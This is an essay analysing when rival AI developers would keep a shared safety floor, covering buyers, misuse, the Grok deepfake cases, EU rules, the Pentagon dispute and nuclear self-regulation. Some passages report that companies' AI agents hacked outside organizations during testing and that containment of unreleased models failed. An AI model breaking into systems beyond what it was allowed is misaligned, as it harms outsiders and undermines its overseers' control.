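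Cheap models still limit how much a safety floor can cost, even if few businesses use them. The average price businesses pay per million tokens fell 41 percent between March and September, to $0.68, and some companies have told Ramp that they now steer employees toward cheaper models by default. Kharazian doesn't think open-weight models are the cause, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's own cheaper models account for most of the growth. A developer that raises its prices to cover a safety floor will be selling to customers who are already looking for savings.

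Customer service's share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, possibly because companies were deploying more chatbots. Kharazian expects these buyers to choose cheap, fast models, though we might hope they would pay for more careful ones, since customer service chatbots can invent refund policies or insult a nearby store.

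### What a few large buyers could require

The average buyer may matter less than these figures suggest. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from business customers on Ramp. Large companies' purchasing departments often give suppliers a list of requirements, and a supplier that fails one loses the whole contract.

That could put much more pressure on a developer than a slightly lower price would. Suppose a floor costs a developer $1 billion a year, as in the earlier model. Morningstar quotes Rolfes's estimate that Anthropic keeps about 44 percent of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. At that margin, customers who spend $2.3 billion a year bring in about $1 billion of profit. Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, so customers who account for a little over 3 percent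 of its sales could make the floor worthwhile by insisting on it.

Business customers can use a safety requirement to put pressure on developers only if they are willing to reject those that don't meet it. If no developer meets the requirement, a bank that needs AI will drop it. Once one good supplier complies, the bank can credibly threaten to reject the others because it has an alternative. A developer that adopts a practice early can therefore let customers demand it from other developers.

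Buyers also tend to require what protects them. A bank will ask where its data is stored, who can see it and what happens after a breach. It has much less reason to ask how a developer contains its unreleased models, even though such containment failed in July. Buyers' requirements may also cover paperwork more than models. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, lets an auditor certify that a company has sound procedures for managing AI risks, but the certificate doesn't rate how any model behaves.

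Large buyers could close part of this gap if they thought an accident elsewhere might interrupt their own service. A bank that depends on OpenAI might not care about Hugging Face, but it would care if regulators forced OpenAI to shut down a model the bank used every day, so it might require proof of good containment.

### When a good reputation works against a common floor

Customers can reward a company for being safer than its rivals only while its rivals are less safe. A reputation for safety therefore differs from the other private benefits, such as preventing a lawsuit, which saves a developer the same money whether or not other developers are careful.

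We can add this to the earlier five-developer model, leaving out any gain from racing. Keeping the floor costs a developer $1 billion a year and brings it a private benefit of $380 million. If only one developer keeps the floor, it also gets $240 million of shared benefit from its own work, plus any extra profit from its reputation. If all five keep it, reputation brings no extra profit, but each developer gets the full $1.2 billion of shared benefit and comes out $580 million ahead.

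- If the reputation is worth less than $380 million a year, the developer loses money by keeping the floor alone and needs an agreement.
- If it is worth between $380 million and $960 million, the developer will keep the floor alone but would still prefer that everyone did.
- If it is worth more than $960 million, the developer will keep the floor alone and would rather its rivals didn't.

The other four companies' safety work is worth $960 million to this developer. A developer that also fears catastrophe values that work more. If the shared benefit is $2 billion, as in the earlier example, that developer would favor a common floor unless its reputation was worth more than $1.6 billion a year. This may be partly why Anthropic, which has the most valuable reputation for safety to lose, keeps asking for rules that would bind its rivals. A developer with the same reputation that doubts catastrophic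 risk might quietly oppose those rules.

A company with a damaged reputation has the opposite incentive. After a summer of bad news about its agents, OpenAI could gain from an audit that both it and Anthropic passed, because customers would have less reason to distinguish between them.

The careful company can also protect its position by supporting a floor lower than its own standards. Its rivals would have to spend more, the careful company would spend nothing extra, and customers could still prefer it for what it did beyond the minimum. Such a floor is still worth having if the other companies are well below it.

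The advantage that the leader in safety keeps depends on what auditors publish. If they report only that each company passed, customers can't tell which companies did more than the minimum, and the leader has less reason to do more. Publishing scores would preserve that incentive, though it might also reveal more about each company's models than rivals should know.

Another developer's accident could also damage the leader's reputation. Trout warns that an AI equivalent of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry's reputation. If one developer's accident made hospitals and banks afraid of all AI agents, the most careful company could lose the most, since it would have the most trusting customers. Someone who doubts catastrophic risk could still worry about this, because an accident far too small to threaten humanity could frighten customers.

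## Why reducing misuse depends on what rivals do

One developer's accident can frighten another developer's customers. Misuse makes rivals depend on each other more, because someone refused by one company can take the same request to another.

Misuse means deliberately using a model to harm someone. A fraudster might use one to write messages from a fake bank, a hacker to break into a company's computers, or an angry ex-partner to make a sexual picture of a woman without her consent. The user has no complaint, because the model does what they want, and the victim is usually not a customer.

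### How the cost returns to the developer

A skeptical developer has a business reason to prevent misuse only if some of the harm falls on the developer itself. SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale, lists several ways misuse could hurt the company. SpaceX tells investors that people have already used its AI for improper purposes, which could bring claims, investigations and damage to its brand. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) quotes a further warning about "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past." According to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*, the company also thinks Grok's looser modes could upset advertisers and limit distribution through some partners.

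Much of this may never happen, but the lawsuits have already cost money. Swift (2026) reports in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* that by August SpaceX had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs. That sum also covers privacy and patent disputes, so it is an upper limit on what SpaceX then expected to pay over Grok's images.

Developers are also targets of misuse. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A developer can stop hackers from using its own model to attack it, but not from using a rival's.

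Sometimes a company other than the AI developer pays for misuse. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-made impersonations of public figures to promote investments. Meta could owe up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for failing to protect its users from advertisements shown on its platforms, while the developer whose model made the impersonations would pay nothing.

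### When a refused user goes elsewhere

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals use each of five developers' models for 1,000 scams a month, or 5,000 in all. Each developer can add safeguards that refuse 80 percent of these requests. Some of the criminals who are refused give up, and the rest switch to a developer without safeguards. Assume for now that every developer's safeguards refuse the same requests, so switching doesn't help if all five have them. The table shows how many scams the safeguards prevent each month.

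| Refused users who switch | One developer has safeguards | Four have them | All five have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| 50% | 400 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 80 | 320 | 4,000 |

If no users switch to a rival after being refused, each developer prevents 800 scams whatever its rivals do. If 90 percent switch, a developer acting alone still refuses 800 requests but prevents only 80 scams. Four developers together prevent 320. If the fifth joins them, that prevents 3,680 more, because refused users no longer have a rival to switch to.

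A developer that acts alone still gets a private benefit, because investigators ask whose model a criminal used. It escapes blame for all 800 scams, including the 720 that go ahead with a rival's model. That may be enough to justify basic safeguards. But attacks on its own computers and public distrust of AI depend on the total amount of misuse, which has hardly changed.

With 90 percent switching, criminals use the last model without safeguards for 3,880 scams a month, nearly four times as many as before. Its developer then has more reason than any other to add safeguards if each scam brings lawyers and investigators, or to continue without them if the new users pay their subscriptions and rarely cause it trouble.

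Switching also changes the earlier repeated game, which assumed that each of five developers supplied a fifth of the shared benefit. Suppose that benefit, $1.2 billion a year, came entirely from less misuse, and that 90 percent of refused users switched. The floor would be harder to start, because a developer that kept it alone would lose $596 million a year instead of $380 million. Once all five had joined, it would be easier to keep, because a developer that abandoned it would destroy most of the benefit and collect only $96 million of it instead of $960 million. With a $500 million gain from racing ahead, the minimum discount factor needed to keep the floor would fall from 0.60 to 0.03.

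That last figure is too optimistic, because a developer that cheated would also pick up paying users whom its rivals had refused. If this raised its gain to $2 billion, the threshold would be 0.72, still below the earlier model's 0.80 for the same gain.

In practice, safeguards differ. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse than others in simulated abuse. If each developer's safeguards miss a random fifth of harmful requests, a user who is refused once and then tries the other four developers has a 59 percent chance of getting through. If 90 percent of refused users did this, a floor kept by all five would prevent about 1,875 scams a month instead of 4,000. Developers could close some of that gap by telling each other which tricks get past their safeguards,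 which would give away few commercial secrets.

### Models that anyone can download

A safety floor shared by five companies can't bind someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. No company sees the request, and the user can remove the developer's safeguards. A criminal needs only one copy, so it helps little that most businesses using downloadable models also pay OpenAI or Anthropic.

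If 90 percent of refused users turned to a downloaded model, all five developers together would prevent only 400 scams a month. Each would account for 80 of them, the same number it would prevent by acting alone. Downloadable models therefore make safeguards less effective and remove the extra benefit of getting every company to join.

But many people wouldn't go to that trouble, because running a large model takes some skill and either a powerful computer or rented chips. If half the users who were refused gave up, the floor would still prevent 2,000 scams.

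How much a floor can reduce misuse also depends on the kind of harm. A fairly old model can write a convincing scam message, so a floor can do little to prevent this use once such a model is available. Some attacks need the strongest models, and a floor can help prevent those until downloadable models catch up. Even a few months' delay may give the people at risk enough time to fix the weakness an attack would exploit.

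### The cost of refusing too much

A model often can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. A security engineer testing an employer's network may ask for the same help as an attacker. Stricter safeguards stop more attackers, but they also turn away more engineers, who may then buy from a rival.

Suppose each of five developers has a million paying customers, each worth $200 a year in profit. Strict safeguards annoy 2 percent of these customers by wrongly refusing their requests, and half of those annoyed will leave if they can find a looser model. If only one developer is strict, it loses 10,000 customers, or $2 million a year. If all five are equally strict, the annoyed customers have no looser model to switch to, so a common floor reduces what wrongful refusals cost each developer. But the first developer to loosen its rules could win 10,000 customers from each of the other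 four, worth $8 million a year.

It could do this quietly by training its model to refuse slightly less often and calling the change an improvement. That might be true, since Claude Opus 5.5 refused harmless questions on 1.6 percent of tries in the reliability exam, so some loosening would do no harm. Companies that share a floor therefore have to measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Otherwise they can't tell whether a rival fixed its mistakes or lowered its standards.

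Checking who the user is can reduce the conflict. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but initially limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. The engineer might then get help that the burglar doesn't. But a small security firm that OpenAI hasn't approved would still have a reason to try a rival's model.

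Refusing a large customer can be much more expensive. Anthropic would not agree to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using them. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned investors other customers might delay or cancel purchases because of the dispute. This was a deliberate refusal, so it doesn't show what mistakes cost, but any developer considering a similar refusal will have noticed that it could lose business.

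### The Grok investigations

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools for making and editing images. People soon used them to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images on the social network X in less than two weeks, including 23,000 that showed children.

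The company reacted within weeks. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, other countries began investigations, and Grok stopped letting non-paying users make or edit images (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). By January 16, X had said Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where that is illegal (IT Brief UK, *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk*, 2026). No regulator had ruled against the company by then, so publicity and lost markets seem to have changed its behavior faster than the law did.

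The changes were incomplete. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit fakes still on the platform. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualized images even when users said the subject hadn't consented. xAI says it tightened its protections promptly and blames the people who misuse Grok. In July it sued one of them, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026).

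Regulators have been slow to penalize X. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case on January 12 and had made no provisional finding by mid-October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography, but Ofcom considered that fault not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom could still fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or ask a court to have it blocked. The European Union hadn't decided its own case by December 3, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, called the case a test of whether Europe enforces its existing rules.

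Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, so 100,000 proven violations would bring a penalty of $250 million. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Hiring 50 more at $1 million each would have cost $50 million. A developer that cared only about profit would have hired them just to avoid that penalty if it had thought the chance of paying was above 20 percent. In 2025, with no comparable case to go by, it might reasonably have guessed lower.

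The plaintiffs also claim that xAI used weak safeguards to win users. Virginia argues that most major developers blocked sexualized images, while xAI removed standard safeguards to promote a product that was behind its rivals. The Record reports that Grok's user base "exploded" that December. If Virginia is right, xAI was in the position of the fifth developer in the table, gaining users whom the other four refused.

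The growth in users doesn't show where they came from, though. xAI had just introduced a new tool to everyone on a large social network, and many people may have tried it on impulse without asking another company's model. Most of these users would have given up if Grok had refused, so xAI could have prevented most of their images on its own. Switching to a rival's model is a bigger problem with determined users, like those who, according to Virginia, traded ways around Grok's limits.

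The remedies also differ in whether they bind one company or many. The MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). That order would bind only xAI, so a determined user could switch to another company's tool. The EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in early December, applies to every company that offers them in Europe. In September, Ofcom (2026) similarly gave tech companies in general a few weeks to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes.

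### Withholding attacks on cryptography

Cryptography keeps bank transfers and private messages secret by scrambling them mathematically. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

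What rivals do matters even more for secrecy about attack methods than for refusals. If OpenAI published a working attack, Anthropic would protect nobody by keeping the same weakness secret. If only one company's models refused to help find such attacks, a capable attacker would use the other company's.

A skeptical developer would have good reason to cooperate in refusing to help with attacks on cryptography, because its own systems rely on the same kinds of cryptography. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that both companies plan to move their systems to newer standards by mid-2027. They also probably lose few sales by refusing to help with these attacks, and each would know at once if the other published one.

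Developers who withhold their methods give up some prestige. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) explained new attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Those attacks affected no system in use, so the company could show what its model had done without exposing anyone. It withheld its methods in a later case, where real systems were at stake.

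The statement is weaker evidence that rivals can keep an agreement on their own. It contains no penalty and no promise from either company to the other, and the government helped decide what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that officials and the companies coordinated their announcements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Either company might have behaved the same way even if the other had found nothing.

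Others may discover the methods even if Anthropic and OpenAI keep them secret. The two companies found weaknesses separately, and they point out that American labs "are not the only research labs." If there is a 5 percent chance each month that someone else discovers the methods and uses or publishes them, a company that finishes replacing its cryptography at the end of June 2027 has about a 70 percent chance of doing so in time. A hospital that takes two years has only about a 29 percent chance.

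## Whether safety earns regulators' goodwill

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before they told the public. Companies that cooperate like this, or that keep a safety floor, may hope officials will treat them better in return.

Regulators might reward a careful company by inspecting it less often and punishing its mistakes more gently. Government departments might buy from it, and legislators might write milder laws for the whole industry. Gentler regulation and government contracts would benefit only that company, but milder laws would also help developers that spent nothing on safety.

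### What Europe offers companies that sign

The European Union has most explicitly offered developers gentler treatment. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that developers can use to comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

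According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will focus on checking that signers follow the code, and signers will benefit from "increased trust." A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code, and may get more requests for information and access to its models. Signing doesn't relieve a company of any duty under the Act, so the Commission is offering signers less paperwork and fewer inspections, but not less safety work. Signers can withdraw at any time.

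In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the code's signers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to Khayat, a lawyer at a French firm, Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it would not sign. Meta's Joel Kaplan argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, while the Commission maintains that it adds no obligations.

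Four of the five leading American developers have therefore accepted the same safety chapter. That is close to a shared floor of practices, but regulators' goodwill may be only a small part of the reason, because the Act would bind these companies even if they hadn't signed.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales pace of $68 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. If keeping the floor lowered the yearly chance of such a fine by 5 percentage points, it would save the company an average of about $100 million a year. That is a tenth of what the floor costs in the earlier repeated game, so a developer would also need other reasons to keep it.

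### Whether signers have been treated better

The first companies to face questions under these powers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed the whole code. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating them because their agents had hacked outside organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked both companies for details, including whether the agents had reached any organization based in the EU. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

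Signing doesn't protect a company from an inquiry. It might still help, because OpenAI and Anthropic had accidents that would have attracted attention whether or not they had signed. To measure the effect of signing, we would need to compare a signer and a non-signer that had similar accidents. Europe's case over Grok doesn't provide that comparison, because it falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

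The Commission promised that for one year it would treat signers of the code that didn't fully comply as acting in good faith. But that year ended on the day its power to fine companies began, so the promise gave signers little that other companies lacked. If the Commission fines a company, that will be a better test, because the Act requires it to consider the company's commitments under the code when it sets the amount.

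The Commission may not be able to fine anyone for the break-ins, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If the exemption applies, the Act will give a skeptical developer little reason to contain its unreleased models, even though unreleased models harmed outsiders in these accidents.

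The inquiries could also make developers less open. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their break-ins publicly. If large fines follow, a skeptical developer may report only what the law requires and define an "incident" as narrowly as it can.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has lost U.S. government business because it limits how customers may use its models. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates in the dispute from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on February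 26, and Trump then ordered the government to stop using its products.

On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk under a 2018 law that lets departments exclude technology that someone might sabotage or manipulate. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Fortune (2026) reported that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off them by mid-June.

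Two courts have disagreed about why the government did this. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on the use of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The judge barred the administration from enforcing measures meant to cut the company off from the federal government.

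On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supports more regulation of AI.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

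In its October prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It warned that officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse than others in contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It also warned that export controls, which the government had placed on its models in June, might return. Such warnings aren't forecasts, but by October the government had already excluded Anthropic from some contracts.

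### Whether a safety floor would cause the same trouble

A defender of the safety floor could reply that the dispute has little to do with it. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon, a customer, use its product in certain ways. A company can spend a quarter of its compute on safety research, or test its models for dangerous abilities, without refusing the Pentagon anything.

The appeals court's reasoning supports this reply, and so does the White House accord, which Anthropic signed alongside its rivals four days after the court ruled against the company. The government had shut Anthropic out over military use but was still willing to make a safety agreement with it.

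The reply works well for research and testing but less well for safeguards built into a model. The majority relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A floor that required every model to refuse certain requests could cause the same conflict. The California ruling is another problem for the reply. If that judge is right, Anthropic's public criticism contributed to its punishment, and a developer that campaigns for a floor could face similar punishment.

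Other companies seem to think the government could do this to them. Industry trade associations and some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in the appeal. After the ruling, CCIA, a technology trade group, complained of new uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

The simplest precaution is to leave military use out of the floor and let each company negotiate its own terms. Developers would have more bargaining power if they refused together, since the Pentagon could hardly have moved so much work off Claude without other suppliers. But competitors who agree not to serve a customer risk an antitrust case, and a skeptical developer would have no reason to give up the sales.

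Even with that precaution, a developer can't count on government contracts to repay its safety work, because the people who award them change with the administration. Suppose a reputation for safety brings in $100 million a year under a friendly administration and loses $200 million a year under a hostile one. The reputation then makes money overall only if friendly administrations are in office more than two-thirds of the time. Customers and courts can change their minds too, but seldom all at once after an election.

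### How the threat of law works

A milder law could be worth far more to a developer than contracts or fewer inspections, because a strict law could affect everything it builds. Companies in many industries have regulated themselves, hoping that legislators would not step in. Legislators have limited time, and fewer of them will fight for a law if the companies already seem to have the problem under control.

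To see when a shared safety floor is worth its cost, suppose a strict law would cost each of five developers $4 billion a year, and the floor makes that law less likely.

| Political situation | Chance of the law without a floor | Chance with a floor | Yearly saving for each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone expects a law | 5% | 2% | $120 million |
| The law could go either way | 50% | 20% | $1.2 billion |
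| The law is almost certain | 95% | 90% | $200 million |

The saving is a shared benefit, so it counts as *S* in the repeated game, where the floor was worth having only if *S* was at least $620 million. With no other shared benefit, only the middle row meets that threshold. The saving is too small in the other rows, either because nobody expects a law or because the law is almost certain and the companies can do little to prevent it.

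The threat of regulation should motivate skeptics especially strongly. A company that fears catastrophe may want a strict law because it would restrain rivals too. A skeptic sees the same law as a burden with almost no benefit, so it may value the floor's protection against regulation more than its worried competitors do. This makes avoiding regulation unusual, because most of the shared benefits are worth at least as much to a company that fears catastrophe as to a skeptic.

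The skeptic would still prefer to leave the safety work to others and share the protection it brings. How easily it could do so depends on how legislators judge the industry. If they look at average conduct, one company can abandon the floor without changing much. If they react to the worst accident, one careless company can bring stricter laws on every company, including itself. A complete floor would then be easier to keep, but a partial one would be nearly useless. Misuse poses a similar problem when users refused by one company switch to a rival.

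A successful safety floor can also weaken the reason for keeping it. Once legislators lose interest in regulating AI, a developer that cuts its safety budget risks little until they take the subject up again. Congress can take years to pass a law, while a company can move its chips from safety work to other work in a day. The threat of regulation lasts longer where a regulator can act without a new law, as in nuclear power.

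Some evidence from other industries supports the theory. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett studied American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies responded by cutting their releases. But growing membership could also mean that more customers and neighbors were complaining, so the companies may have feared bad publicity as well as, or instead of, regulation.

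A more direct example comes from California, where the governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) calls far weaker. By then, several leading companies had written the kind of safety framework that SB 53 requires, which may have persuaded legislators that a lighter law was enough. But lobbying against SB 1047 may have mattered more, and a company without a safety framework would have benefited just as much from the veto.

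### How the 2026 elections moved the threat

In early 2026 AI developers had little to fear from Congress, and in March the White House was asking it to limit how states could regulate them. By August politicians of both parties were increasingly campaigning against AI, according to Gizmodo. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI.

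In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The AI policy publication Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

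Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups favoring safety did well. A skeptic could seek milder laws through political spending instead of a safety floor. A $100 million campaign fund costs a tenth as much as a $1 billion floor, so the skeptic would choose the fund if it worked nearly as well, but after November the skeptic has less reason to expect that it would.

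President Trump can still veto any bill until January 2029, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Suppose the election raised the yearly chance of the $4 billion law from 5 percent to only 30 percent, and a floor would reduce it to 10 percent. The floor would save each developer $800 million a year on average, enough to make it worth having. But with *R* at 500, the threshold would be 0.84, so an established company with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep the floor, while the startup in the earlier example, at 0.73, would cheat.

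A safety floor also can't substitute for every law. People who want to ban superintelligence object to what the companies are trying to build, and better testing won't satisfy them. Casar's priority for the next Congress, a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, poses the same problem. These bans would hurt developers the most, but a floor might do little to prevent them, except by winning over legislators who would vote for a ban only if they saw no alternative.

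A floor could more easily prevent a law that requires risk assessments and outside audits, because the floor would already provide them. But complying with such a law might cost a developer about as much as keeping the floor. A skeptical developer would then gain little by keeping the floor to avoid the law, and might even prefer the law because it would also bind rivals. Supporting a floor may also not earn a company much goodwill if officials see a request for common rules as an attempt to shut out competitors, as Sacks saw Amodei's plan.

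The timing of the White House accord fits the view that companies were responding to the threat of legislation. They signed it about five weeks before the election, and their deadline for hiring auditors falls just before the new Congress takes office. However, the summer's break-ins had given them another reason to act. A more revealing test would come if a veto or a later election made a strict law unlikely again, because a company that had mainly feared Congress would then have little reason to renew its auditors' contracts.

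## What happened when rivals agreed on safety

The White House accord is little more than two months old, but two older agreements have much longer records. American nuclear power companies have policed each other's safety since 1979, and their plants became far more reliable. American chemical companies adopted a joint safety program in 1989, and its members then cut their pollution no faster than companies that stayed out. Both programs followed accidents that had frightened the public, and each industry wanted to repair its members' shared reputation. The programs differed mainly in who checked the members and what consequences they faced for cheating.

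### Why nuclear operators were "hostages of each other"

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Until then, American utilities had paid little attention to how others ran their reactors. Rees's history of what followed, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes each company as behaving like an "island unto itself."

The Three Mile Island accident had no detectable effect on public health, but it hurt every utility with a reactor, however well the utility ran its own plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied nuclear power in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies, concluded that the reaction to the accident had kept the nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades.

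Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 26 utilities has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of an accident that would cost every utility $1 billion. Each utility then expects to lose about $26 million a year, but only $1 million of that comes from its own reactors. If a precaution prevents these accidents and costs each utility $5 million a year, no utility gains by taking it alone, but if all 26 take it, each comes out about $21 million a year ahead.

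The operators had enough reason to care how other operators ran their plants without believing in catastrophe, because they had seen that an accident with no proven victims could cripple their business. This makes them a better analogy for skeptical AI developers than most of today's AI companies, whose leaders say they fear something far worse.

A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. According to Trout, other plant owners then pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

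### How the nuclear institute inspects plants

A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, as well as obey stricter federal ones. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By 2010 it covered all 104 nuclear power reactors in the country, at 66 sites.

INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of them work for INPO full-time, and another third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest come from other utilities for a single inspection. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the plant, and a week or two writing and reviewing its findings. Team members watch the staff handle simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, training and how the plant learns from its mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because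 it doesn't want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. According to the oil spill commission, about 40 percent of sites had a 1 in 2010, 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it at the meeting. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

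Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said the involvement of chief executives was the key to INPO's success. He said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units (Claims Journal, 2010).

The public never sees the grades, but every other operator does. In the earlier repeated game, whether cheating was worthwhile depended on how quickly rivals found out, so grades that only rivals see can deter cheating as well as published ones. The auditors AI companies are now hiring could likewise report to all the signers without telling customers or foreign competitors anything.

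INPO is also well funded. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor. It pays salaries that match the industry's, so it can hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect, while government inspectors often know less.

### What it costs to ignore the institute

Utilities insure their own plants against damage through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL's staff visit INPO's offices at least once a year to look at the grades, and NEIL charges less for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally strict oversight. No utility has tried this, and the oil spill commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss ending coverage for any that did. A utility would find it very hard to run a reactor without insurance, whereas a skeptical AI developer can decline insurance that comes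 with conditions.

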